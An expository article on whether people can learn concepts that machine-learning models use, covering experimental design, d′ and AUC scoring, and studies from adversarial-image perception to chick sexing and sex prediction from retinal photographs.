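# When people fail to learn a machine's concept: unlearnable concept or poor teaching?

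## What a teaching experiment tests and what counts as failure

A machine-learning model learns from data to tell things apart, such as healthy from diseased tissue or a strong chess move from a weak one. Some of the distinctions it uses match categories that people already have, but others have no name. A *machine concept* is any distinction, named or not, that a trained model represents or uses.

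Researchers sometimes try to teach machine concepts to people. Chess grandmasters have studied the calculations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. Doctors have practised telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and volunteers have tried to sort coloured figures by features that a neural network learned easily. When the learners do not improve, it is hard to tell whether people cannot learn the concept or the teaching was bad. A better lesson would help only in the second case.

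Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the AlphaZero study, define a concept as a unit of knowledge that contains information useful for some task and leaves out whatever is irrelevant to it. By that definition, a person has acquired a concept when they can use it, and feeling that they understand it is not enough. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, set a similar standard in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that Michie called a learning machine weak if it only improves its own predictions, strong if it also writes down what it has learned in explicit symbols, and ultra-strong if it can teach the result to a human who can then apply it.

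### Running the experiment

The researchers choose a concept and a *teaching set* of examples, measure a baseline, teach, and then give a *held-out test* on cases that were not in the teaching set. The cases have to be new because anyone with a decent memory can memorize twenty pictures without learning the concept.

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) ran a teaching experiment with online crowd workers. In one task, learners had to recognise three handwritten Chinese characters, those for grass, mound and stem. They saw 20 teaching images picked by an algorithm, one at a time, and guessed each character before getting the right answer. With the answer, some groups also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced a neural network. All learners were then tested on 20 images without feedback. These characters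 are human categories that people already learn to read, so poor test results cannot mean that the concepts are unlearnable.

Researchers can measure a baseline by testing the same people before the lesson, or by testing a comparable group that gets a different lesson or none. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, use the comparison between groups to turn Michie's standard into a formula:

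E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h

Here τ_ex is the average score of people who studied a machine's explanations, and τ_h is the average score of a separate group who studied only the examples and had to work out the concept themselves. Both groups answer new questions. The machine qualifies as ultra-strong only if τ_ex − τ_h is reliably above zero.

Only testing learners can measure how well an explanation teaches. Ai and colleagues had language models write explanations of a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, and had other runs of language models grade them. The graders preferred these explanations to the hand-made templates of earlier studies, but in a trial with 144 people, the new explanations gave no advantage over self-learning.

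### Reading the score

The *chance level* is the score to expect from guessing. With m equally likely answers it is 1/m, so 33% for three characters and 50% for two. One person's score on a short test is weak evidence of learning, because someone who guesses on 20 three-way questions will get half or more right about one time in eleven. Averages over many people vary far less.

A teaching experiment may fail even when its learners beat chance. On the Chinese characters, people who studied randomly chosen images with plain labels scored 47%, and people who studied the algorithm's selection with heat maps scored 46%. Groups of about forty would almost never average 46% by luck, so unless many of the learners could already read the characters, they had learned something, but the algorithm had added nothing. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the experiment was testing the learners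 or the teaching method, and writing only that "participants did not learn" doesn't make clear which.

Percent correct has another weakness, which shows when the learner sees one item at a time and has to say whether it belongs to the category. Some people say yes freely and others only when they are nearly certain. The usual remedy is *d′* (d-prime), a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, corrected for a habit of favouring one answer:

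d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of yes answers among items that belong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of yes answers among items that do not. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of item apart.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0. If half of the items belong to the category, this person gets 81% right. If the same person becomes more cautious, and the hit rate drops to 0.1587 and the false-alarm rate to 0.0013, the z values become −1.0 and −3.0. The d′ is still 2.0, but only 58% of the answers are right. An experimenter who looked only at percent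 correct would see performance barely above chance.

The correction assumes that the learner's impressions of the two kinds of item follow normal curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal width is often doubtful. A *two-alternative forced choice* largely avoids the problem. The learner sees two items, one of which belongs to the category, and must say which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and how readily the learner says yes no longer matters, because they only compare the items with each other.

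Forced choice also lets us compare human scores with machine scores. Engineers often grade a classifier by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance. In forced choice, a person does the same ranking, so their proportion correct should equal the AUC. Under the normal-curve assumption, a d′ of 2.0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. The person in the example could therefore score 58%, 81% or 92% with the same knowledge, and comparing a human's percent correct on yes-or-no questions with a model's AUC makes the human look worse than they are.

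### The chain behind a score

For learning to show up in a held-out test, quite a lot has to go right.

1. The examples contain the concept. If a simpler rule also fits the whole teaching set, a learner may reasonably pick up that rule.
2. The learner can perceive the difference, at the size, contrast and viewing time on offer.
3. The learner finds the relevant feature among all the others that vary from case to case.
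4. There are enough examples, and they come in an order the learner can use.
5. The learner starts from suitable assumptions about what kind of rule to expect, or the teacher has allowed for unsuitable ones.
6. The learner can hold in mind, and combine, everything the concept requires.
7. The test is fair. It covers the concept that the lesson covered, at similar difficulty, and the scoring does not hide what people know. In the AlphaZero study, grandmasters often mentioned the program's move in their notes, then chose another and got no credit.

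If all seven conditions hold, the score should rise. If it doesn't, at least one condition is false, but logic alone can't show which. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics. Physicists always test a group of hypotheses together, so when the prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses*, 1975). Schut and colleagues faced this problem when one grandmaster did not pick up a chess concept. They suggested that it "may be inherently difficult and require further examples to learn", which combines an explanation about the concept with one about the teaching.

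The remedy is to test the links separately, as far as possible. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) went further than most studies in doing this. Volunteers sorted figures built from coloured patches into five categories, so chance was 20%. In one experiment, the only clue to the category was either the colour of a single segment of the figure or the position and colour of a single patch. A neural network learned to use both clues, but people scored 21% and 17% after 500 training trials with feedback.

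The volunteers could probably see the clues. In a pilot study, people who had looked at one highlighted patch could click on the same position in another image, typically missing its centre by only a quarter of a patch's width. Scores stayed at chance even when Malhotra and colleagues told a new group what to look for, showed each picture for three seconds instead of one, and raised the bonus for good performance. This suggests that the volunteers' problem wasn't just failing to find the right feature. The procedure did work when volunteers could go by the colour of the whole figure, and they reached 99%.

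These checks make some explanations much less likely but do not rule out others. The pilot showed that people can locate one patch when they know which patch matters, but that is easier than keeping track of five segment colours at once. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that limited memory and attention caused the failure. Participants may also have had too little practice.

### Four meanings of "people could not learn it"

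The sentence can make claims of very different size, and a paper's abstract may make a bigger one than its results section can carry.

The most modest claim is that people did not learn the concept *in this experiment*. Supporting it requires a proper baseline and enough learners and test questions to detect a worthwhile gain. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small or noisy study can produce that result even when people have learned. The range of plausible gains should exclude any gain worth having. Malhotra and colleagues had only ten people per condition, but each answered 75 test questions. With pure guessing, a group's average would nearly always be within about three points of 20%, and both groups' averages fell in that range.

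The claim that people cannot learn the concept *by this method* needs more evidence. One unlucky teaching set could make a good method fail, so the experiment has to be repeated with new learners and new examples chosen in the same way. The claim is also much stronger if another method succeeds, as happened in a study by Mac Aodha and colleagues. Their algorithm had chosen images on the assumption that learners judge similarity as a neural network does. They then asked crowd workers to group the characters by appearance, rebuilt the algorithm's similarity measure from those groupings, and rated by hand how clear the heat maps were. With the new selection, learners scored 65% instead of 46%. The characters were the same, but the researchers changed the similarity measure and the clarity ratings together, so it is uncertain which raised the scores. The original version had worked better on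 cross-sectional scans of diseased and healthy eyes, where learners reached 72%, against 51% for random images with labels. Anyone making a claim about a method therefore has to specify which concept it was used to teach.

The next claim is that a particular kind of learner, such as novices or adults without medical training, cannot acquire the concept. To support it, several different teaching methods must fail, and each should first have worked on a *positive control concept*, one that such people are known to be able to learn. In the circuit study, a failed method could easily have been mistaken for a limit of the learners. Among the 56 participants who had done well on their first question, Ai and colleagues found that short explanations written by experts raised scores on circuit problems by about one standard deviation over self-learning, while longer machine-written ones did not raise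 them. This was an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, and it may not hold up. If it does, these participants could learn the strategy, and the machine-written explanations were the obstacle. The results for the other 88 participants don't establish that weaker starters cannot learn it. That conclusion would require trying more than two ways of explaining the strategy to them, and defining "weaker" by something other than a single question.

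The strongest claim is that *no human* could learn the concept. No number of failed experiments can establish this, because another method or learner might succeed. It requires an argument from a limit that applies to everyone. For example, the information might be missing from anything a person can sense in the material, or the task might require people to hold more in mind at once than anyone has been able to. Malhotra and colleagues have better evidence than most, but they explicitly decline to say that humans could never learn to use features other than shape. They allow that with much more training, some people might learn to use some of them.

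Even an argument that a concept is unlearnable because of a human limit depends on the conditions. A neural network computes its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, which a person with the network's weights, a pencil and unlimited time could carry out. For an image classifier that can mean billions of steps per picture, and at one step a second each billion takes almost 32 years. Nobody would call this learning the concept, but ruling it out requires a limit on time and aids, so the claim that the concept is unlearnable should state those limits. Milder aids matter too, since a magnifying glass can make up for a failure of perception and a notepad for a failure of memory.

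*Unlearnable* should therefore mean not learnable by people within stated limits of time, aids and teaching method. The experiment with coloured figures shows only that adults did not learn to sort by the colour of one segment when they saw each figure for one second, got feedback over 500 trials and were not told what to look for. It does not show whether they could learn with a printed sheet of past examples and a minute per figure.

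## Whether learners can see the difference at all

Nobody can learn to sort pictures by a difference they cannot perceive. The coloured patches in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments were probably visible, but neural networks can also use differences that are too faint, fine or brief for people to see.

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers, 150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and it can respond to tiny changes in any of them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues describe a well-known example in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), in which a small change to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon. The change is smaller than one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, so such a file cannot store it. Zhou and Firestone point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that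 changes like this are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. When that happens, the viewer is shown two identical pictures, and no teaching could help them tell the two apart.

Faint changes can have large effects because a network adds up evidence from the whole image. Imagine a classifier that multiplies each of an image's n numbers by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results. Raising every number with weight +1 by a small amount ε and lowering all the others by ε raises the sum by nε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the sum by only √n × ε. With 150,528 numbers, the designed change is about 388 times as effective as the random one, though both may look like faint noise. Real networks are much more complicated, but they also combine many small differences.

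Human vision is also sharp only in roughly the central five degrees of the visual field, so people can miss a fine pattern near the edge of a picture unless they look straight at it. Even a very brief look can be enough to recognize an object. In *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds each and still picked the right one of 16 animals 75% of the time. But people may need a longer look to see a subtler feature, while a network receives the whole image however briefly it is shown.

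### Testing visibility without a category

A same-or-different test checks whether people can see a difference without requiring them to learn a concept. The experimenter shows pairs of pictures, some identical and some differing only in the feature the model uses, and asks whether the two are the same. People don't have to work out a category, so a bad teaching set cannot explain a failure. Scoring with d′ accounts for people who answer "same" whenever they are in doubt.

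The test is worth running twice, first with the lesson's picture size and viewing time, and then with the pictures side by side, unlimited time and a zoom button. If people fail only the first version, the lesson needs a better display. If they fail both, the feature is probably too faint for them even in good conditions. If they pass both, invisibility probably isn't why they failed to learn the concept, although comparing two pictures is easier than noticing the feature in one picture among many that vary in other ways.

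In a detection test, people see one picture at a time and say whether it has been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes such a test with 330 participants. Each picture appeared in its original form and at four strengths of alteration, from 1 to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Because four fifths of the pictures were altered, someone who always answered "altered" would be right 80% of the time.

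Researchers often summarize results like these as a single number, the detection threshold. It is the strength at which people reach an accuracy chosen by convention, such as 75% correct in a forced choice. Just below the threshold, people still do better than guessing, so a feature can be "below threshold" and still influence their answers.

### Enlarging the feature and fading it back

If a feature is too faint, the teacher can exaggerate it at first and then reduce it to its natural strength. Talbot and colleagues did this with a neural network. For each training picture, they calculated which small pixel changes would most increase the network's score for the correct category, and applied those changes up to a limit. Training had eight blocks of 16 pictures. They halved the limit after each block and left the pictures in the last two blocks unaltered. The final test used 40 new, unaltered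 pictures.

Learners trained on pictures whose exaggeration gradually faded scored 58% on four kinds of moth, where chance was 25%, compared with 47% for learners trained on ordinary pictures. On four kinds of skin lesion, the scores were 45% and 38%. When Talbot and colleagues showed the exaggerated pictures in scrambled order, learners scored 53% on moths and 39% on lesions, which suggests that the gradual fading helped.

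Learners succeeded on unaltered test pictures, so they must have been able to see the useful features at their natural strength. The exaggeration may have shown them what to look for, such as the spots on a moth's wings, or removed distractions. If the features had been too faint to see without exaggeration, learners would have sorted the exaggerated pictures well but fallen back to chance as the exaggeration was reduced, however long they practised.

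Another option is to present the feature in a different form. Suppose a model tells two kinds of tissue apart by a 1% difference in average redness. A researcher could show each sample's redness as a bar on a magnified scale or as the pitch of a tone. If people then learn to sort the samples, the concept is learnable and the original picture was the obstacle. But showing only redness also tells learners which feature matters. Showing several irrelevant measurements alongside it would leave learners to find the relevant one themselves, and so isolate the effect of visibility.

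Either method can accidentally replace the concept with an easier one. Talbot and colleagues noticed that strongly exaggerated pictures of harmless moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. A learner might learn to recognize smooth blobs and then misjudge the many harmless moles that look different. Researchers should therefore run the altered items, including the borderline cases, through the model to check that it still treats them as the same concept.

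That check is weak when the same model guided the alteration, because the procedure selects any change that raises that model's score. A separately trained model gives a fairer test. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a second network with the same design but different random starting values. An image classifier can't read a graph or a tone, but researchers can test whether a rule based only on the plotted measurement reproduces the model's labels on new images.

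### Showing the same items twice

Two people can score near chance for different reasons. One may see nothing useful and guess, while the other sees the pictures clearly and follows a wrong rule. To tell them apart, the experimenter can show the same items again without announcing it and count how often each person repeats their first answer.

If someone takes a two-choice test twice and each answer has an independent 60% chance of being right, they will give the same answer both times on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the items. Someone who applies a fixed rule without error may also score 60%, but will repeat their answer on every item. Low agreement between the two attempts therefore suggests random noise in the observer, which larger pictures or longer viewing might reduce, while repeated wrong answers suggest a wrong strategy, which calls for different teaching.

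High agreement can also occur when participants can't see the difference. A participant who always presses the left button will be perfectly consistent if the answers stay in the same places, and someone who remembers a picture may repeat their old answer. Moving the answers between buttons and using many items helps with these problems. The two presentations of an item should also come close together or after training, because the answers of a learner who changes their mind about the rule in between will look noisy.

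Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Signal but not noise changes with perceptual learning*, used the method to find out what practice changes in perception. Their observers had to say which of ten faces, or which of ten abstract textures, they had just seen under a layer of random visual noise. They got feedback after every answer. The researchers measured how strong the face or texture had to be for people to identify it half of the time, and fitted the results to this equation:

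E = k(N_e + N_i)

E is the signal energy the person needs, N_e is the noise in the picture, and N_i is the noise inside the person, expressed as an equivalent amount of noise in the picture. The factor k is larger when the person uses the information on the screen less efficiently. Over four to six sessions of 775 trials each, k fell and N_i stayed about the same.

This did not settle the matter, because some internal noise may grow with the strength of the picture. If this part of the noise is m times the total input, and N_c is the constant part, the equation becomes:

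E = [k(1 + m) / (1 − km)] × (N_e + N_c)

A drop in m now has the same effect as a drop in k. Gold and colleagues therefore gave four new observers three sessions with the faces. Each session consisted of two identical blocks of 200 trials, but the observers did not know that the trials repeated. If practice had reduced their internal noise, their responses would have become more consistent than their scores predicted. Their scores improved, but the relation between accuracy and consistency did not change. Practice had made them better at extracting the signal without changing their internal noise.

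Only seven people took part in the two experiments, and they were identifying ten fixed patterns, so the result may not apply to every kind of visual learning. But it shows that a visibility test on the first day can underestimate what people will be able to see later. The observers in the first face experiment did 4,650 trials each, far more than in most teaching experiments.

### Images altered to mislead neural networks

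The longest-running debate about whether people can see what a network uses concerns *adversarial images*, which are designed to make a network give a wrong answer. Many researchers assumed that small alterations made for this purpose had no effect on people.

Elsayed and colleagues tested the assumption with 38 people. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted the viewer's processing of it. The participants then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some pictures by 32 steps on the 255-step scale, which was noticeable but wouldn't change what an unhurried viewer would call the animal. They designed the alterations to mislead ten networks at once, after adding a filter to the networks' input that blurred images roughly as the eye does.

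The alterations led to more errors, but any visual noise might do that. As a control, the researchers flipped each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. Most participants did worse with the unflipped version: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the intended category more often than chance, so the alterations had pushed their answers towards it.

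Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. On average, they chose the version that the networks rated as more cat-like a few percentage points more often than chance. The paper also reports a brief-viewing experiment, but its design and participant numbers match those of Elsayed and colleagues, so it is probably not an independent replication.

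In the most convincing of these experiments, the researchers altered one version of a picture towards one category, such as cat, and the other version towards a different category, such as truck. They asked people which version was more cat-like on some trials and which was more truck-like on others. People's choices shifted with the question, so they were not just picking the sharper image. With alterations of only 2 steps, people picked the version altered towards the named category on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to design the alterations did so on 85.3%.

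Zhou and Firestone worked mostly with more visible alterations, and with patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as objects. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. For 48 such patterns, 98% of participants matched the network more often than chance when they had two labels to choose from. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran new experiments with ten of the patterns. The size of the agreement depended heavily on the choices that people had:

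| Labels on offer | Agreement with the network | Chance | Experiment by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random other one | 74% | 50% | Zhou and Firestone |
| The network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% | Zhou and Firestone |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% | Zhou and Firestone |
| The network's label and three random ones | 50% | 25% | Dujmović and colleagues |
| The network's label and three that share visible features with the picture | 28.5% | 25% | Dujmović and colleagues |

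The drop in the last row suggests that people had been matching rough features such as colour and curvature. An orange curve looks more like a volcano than a bagel, but it looks just as much like a table lamp. Counting how many participants beat chance had hidden this. Zhou and Firestone reported that, with 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% would have done so by guessing at random, and that nobody had matched the network on as many as half of the pictures. Their own noise-like pictures, made to mislead two standard networks, produced no agreement above chance.

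Despite these results, the missing information may sometimes have been visible. Dujmović and colleagues point out that networks also go wrong when an image's colours or an object's pose changes, and people can easily see these changes. They argue that in such cases people see the features but ignore them.

A study of sound shows even more clearly that results depend on what people are asked to do. An earlier team had distorted voice commands so that a speech-recognition program still understood them, and reported that no listener could write them down. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) made new clips with the same method and asked easier questions. When listeners heard a clip forwards and backwards and had to say which version contained speech, they were right 70.6% of the time. With one clip at a time they were right 62.2% of the time, though the d′ values were fairly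 similar, about 0.8 and 0.6. They could also choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase (67.6%) and the answer to a spoken sum (64.6%), which required making out nearly every word. Chance was 50% in each test. Listeners in the earlier test could not transcribe the commands, but "unintelligible" was too strong a description of this kind of speech.

Whether people can see an alteration also depends on the network used to design it. Gaziv and colleagues showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. Alterations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. The researchers then used a network that had undergone *adversarial training*, meaning that its training included images designed to mislead it. With alterations of the same overall size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers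 aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The total change was less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs, and random noise of that size does not change people's answers. So we cannot predict from the size of a change whether people will see it, and a teacher who wants to exaggerate a feature for human learners would do better to use an adversarially trained network, as Talbot and colleagues did.

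Such networks still don't classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four adversarially trained networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each network matched people's choices about half of the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%. The average had to be near 50%, because whichever answer a person chose, one network matched it and the other didn't, but none of the four did clearly better than the others. Another 17 networks, not used to make the images, matched people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. People could evidently see enough in these images to agree with each other, so poor eyesight cannot explain most of the gap.

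### From a small bias to a learned category

The 52% in the side-by-side experiment shows that some information from a very faint alteration reached people's judgements, but not that they could learn a category from it. They already knew what cats and trucks look like, and nobody was teaching them a new distinction. The figure is also an average over many people and pictures. A learning test would need about 4,900 two-choice questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one person whose true accuracy was 52% from someone who guesses, at the usual 5% significance level.

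A chance score from untrained viewers does not show that learning is impossible either, because practice can improve how well people extract a signal. Zhou and Firestone found that over eight trials, people got better at matching labels to pictures that looked like television static. But all eight pictures were on the screen in every trial, so participants may have improved by ruling out the ones they had already chosen.

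A direct test would train people to tell pictures altered towards one category from the same pictures altered towards another. They would need several thousand trials with feedback, as in the experiment by Gold and colleagues, and then a test on new pictures. If they still scored about 52%, but did well after the same training with stronger alterations, poor visibility would be a convincing explanation.

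## Finding the relevant feature and being able to use it

People can see a difference clearly and still fail to sort by it. Pictures vary in many ways at once, so a learner first has to find the feature that goes with the category. Then they have to use it, by reading its value on each new picture and knowing which value belongs to which category. A birdwatcher may fail at the first step by never thinking to check leg colour, or at the second by checking it but mixing up which colour belongs to which species.

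Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied similar tasks separately. They told some learners which attributes mattered and had them work out the rule, and told others the form of the rule and had them find the attributes. A simple first test for a machine concept is to tell people the relevant feature and teach them again. If they now succeed, the obstacle was probably finding the feature. If they still fail, and the feature does predict the category, they probably have trouble using it.

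### A minute of instruction on chicks

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, to avoid the expense of feeding males. The sexes differ in a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers look at it for about half a second and are right more than 98% of the time. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five of them, who estimated that they had taken an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. According to Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, experts say they often have no idea how they decide.

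Irving Biederman, a psychologist of vision, had looked at a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without working out how the sexes differed. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the beads bulged outwards in males and were flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed with it.

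To test how much this rule helped, the researchers asked 36 students and staff with no experience of chicks to sort the 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Half of them then spent about a minute reading instructions that explained where the bead is and that male beads look round, like a ball or a watermelon, while female ones look pointed or flat. Everyone sorted the pictures again in a different order. Nobody got any feedback.

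People who read the sheet scored 84%, up from about 60% before the lesson. Those who did not read it went from 59% to 54%, so looking at the pictures a second time did not help. The five professionals scored only 72%, partly because the pictures showed many rare and difficult types.

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before the lesson to 0.82 afterwards. If the novices had reached a similar score in some other way, they would probably have misjudged different pictures. This comparison is a good check on whether learners have picked up an expert's concept or one that works about as well, and researchers could run it with a neural network in place of the experts.

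The experiment has some weaknesses. The novices saw the same 18 pictures before and after the lesson, and the researchers had worked out the rule from those pictures, so the rule was not tested on new ones. Memory can't explain the improvement, because nobody had told the novices the answers, but the rule may fit these pictures better than it fits others. The two groups also came from different universities. A minute's reading does not make anyone a professional sexer, because sexers have to handle live birds and spend years learning rare types in which the bulge is hard to see.

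Even so, the novices could use the feature almost as soon as they knew about it. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked their answers, so they had to find the feature themselves.

### Doctors and the sex of an eye

Ophthalmologists examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for signs of disease. They cannot tell from a photograph whether the patient is male or female, but neural networks can. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what such a network had learned and teach it to doctors. No human expert could tell the researchers where in the photographs to look, so they had to start from the network.

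They trained it on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. It reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on new photographs from two sources. Their heat maps mainly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

Like Carlson's circles, a heat map marks a place without showing what matters there. The same group acknowledged this in a later study of diabetic eyes, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), so they also used a procedure that alters a photograph until the network rates it as strongly male or strongly female. In the male versions, thick tubes resembling blood vessels appeared and the edge of the optic disc became sharper, while in the female versions the disc faded.

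Looking at such pictures is a subjective business, so Delavari and colleagues treated their impressions as guesses to test. They wrote down 14 measurable differences between male and female eyes and checked them on 100 photographs that had played no part in training. Nine held up. They checked those nine on another 400 photographs, and five survived:

- The blood vessels in male eyes have a greater total length.
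- They have more branches.
- They have more nodes, the points that the branches connect.
- They cover more of the upper quarter of the retina on the side of the temple.
- The ring around the optic disc is darker in male eyes.

The second check ruled out some false leads. In the first set of photographs, the optic disc was larger in men by 0.71 standard deviations, a substantial difference. In the second set, the gap was only 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance.

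For the teaching experiment, the researchers recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. The test was a two-alternative forced choice: participants saw one male and one female retina side by side and picked the male one, with no time limit. They judged 100 pairs without feedback, watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, practised on 50 pairs with feedback, and then judged 100 pairs without feedback again. The presentation and practice together took about 15 minutes.

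| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group could do the task before the lesson, and both improved by about 14 percentage points after it. The participants must already have been able to see the relevant differences, or a lesson this short would not have helped, but they had not known which ones mattered.

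The spread of the scores fits this account. If all the non-experts had been guessing before the lesson, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 5 points, but it was 8. Some of them were probably following a correct hunch and others a wrong one. After the lesson, the standard deviation was about 4 points in both groups, no more than chance would produce among people of equal skill.

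### Why years of practice had not helped

People who look at retinas for a living did no better than complete beginners because their work had not trained them for this task. Doctors examine retinal photographs for signs of disease. They have no reason to guess the patient's sex, let alone check whether the guess was right, so their practice teaches them very little about telling male and female retinas apart.

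Delavari and colleagues suggest that in their task, as in the one on chicks, the main difficulty is identifying the crucial feature, and that applying it is easy once somebody has pointed it out. The ophthalmologists' experience did not help them apply the feature either. They improved no more than the beginners and scored slightly lower during practice.

The retinal lesson still produced much lower scores than the one on chicks, and the kind of feature may be part of the reason. Biederman and Shiffrar argue that people quickly see whether an outline curves outwards or inwards, a distinction that looks the same from almost any angle, but are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. All five retinal differences are matters of degree, and they are small. Male and female eyes differ by only 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations on each measure. If the measurements are normally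 distributed, someone who judged every pair perfectly on one measure would be right only 55% to 58% of the time.

This makes the learners' 66% look surprisingly high. Even if the five measures were independent and people combined them perfectly, they would get only about 65% right, and the measures overlap, since three of them describe the same network of vessels. Perhaps the test pairs differed more clearly than average, or the learners picked up something during practice that the five measures miss. The article does not explain how the researchers chose the pairs.

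### Higher scores during the lesson than after it

Scores fell between the middle and the end of the lesson, by 8 points among the ophthalmologists and 14 among the non-experts, whereas learners usually improve. Luck can't explain the drop, because each group's averages come from more than a thousand practice answers.

One possible cause is that the practice pairs were easier, perhaps because the researchers chose clear examples to teach from. People may also have remembered the description well during practice but begun to forget it by the final test, which was twice as long and may have been tiring. The feedback may have helped too. It came after each answer, so it could not give that answer away, but it could stop people from drifting towards a different rule on later pairs.

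If the practice pairs were easier, 66% is the better estimate of what people learned. If people forgot the rule or lost concentration, 66% underestimates it, and a reminder halfway through the test might have raised the score. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by swapping the practice and test pairs for half of the participants. If the practice pairs were easier, those participants would score higher on the test than in practice.

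Before the lesson, Delavari and colleagues tested how well everyone recognised unfamiliar objects. People who did well on this test also tended to score higher during practice, but they did not improve more from the first block of pairs to the last. The researchers suggest that this ability may help people mainly while they are getting feedback. The link was not very solid, because among the ophthalmologists it depended largely on one person.

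### Telling people the wrong thing

Every participant in the retina study got both the description and the practice, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) is a useful comparison because its participants got the same amount of practice with a different description.

Their network identified a patient's sex correctly 82.9% of the time. To see which parts of the picture it depended on, they covered small areas one at a time with a grey square and recorded how the network's answer changed. The area around the optic disc mattered most. After inspecting hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angle between certain blood vessels differed between men and women, and they built an online quiz around the angle that was easiest to judge by eye. The quiz explained what to look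 for, gave 50 practice images with feedback, and then tested people on 50 more. About 210 people finished it and scored 54% on average.

Dieck and colleagues report that the top performers reached around 70%, but this is weak evidence that some people had a special talent. If all 210 had a true accuracy of 54%, a few of them would score 70% or above by chance on a test of 50 questions.

The two studies differ in other ways too. The quiz seems to have shown one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. But this explains little of the gap, because under the usual normal-curve assumptions, 54% on single photographs corresponds to about 56% on pairs, still well below 66%. People taking an internet quiz may also try less hard than volunteers in a study. Still, the comparison suggests that 50 rounds of feedback are not enough on their own, and that the description in the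 later study made a real difference.

Dieck and colleagues' participants knew what to look for and still did badly. The angle between two veins may not reveal much about a person's sex, so the poor results don't show that people can't judge the angle. Before blaming the learners, researchers should measure the feature with software and work out how often a simple rule based on it gives the right answer. If the rule is right only 56% of the time, people who follow it faithfully will score about 56%.

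Dieck and colleagues concluded that their network was also using unidentified features. The later study probably left some features unidentified too. In the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, senior researcher Ipek Oruc says that the gap between 66% and a perfect score suggests that more differences remain to be discovered.

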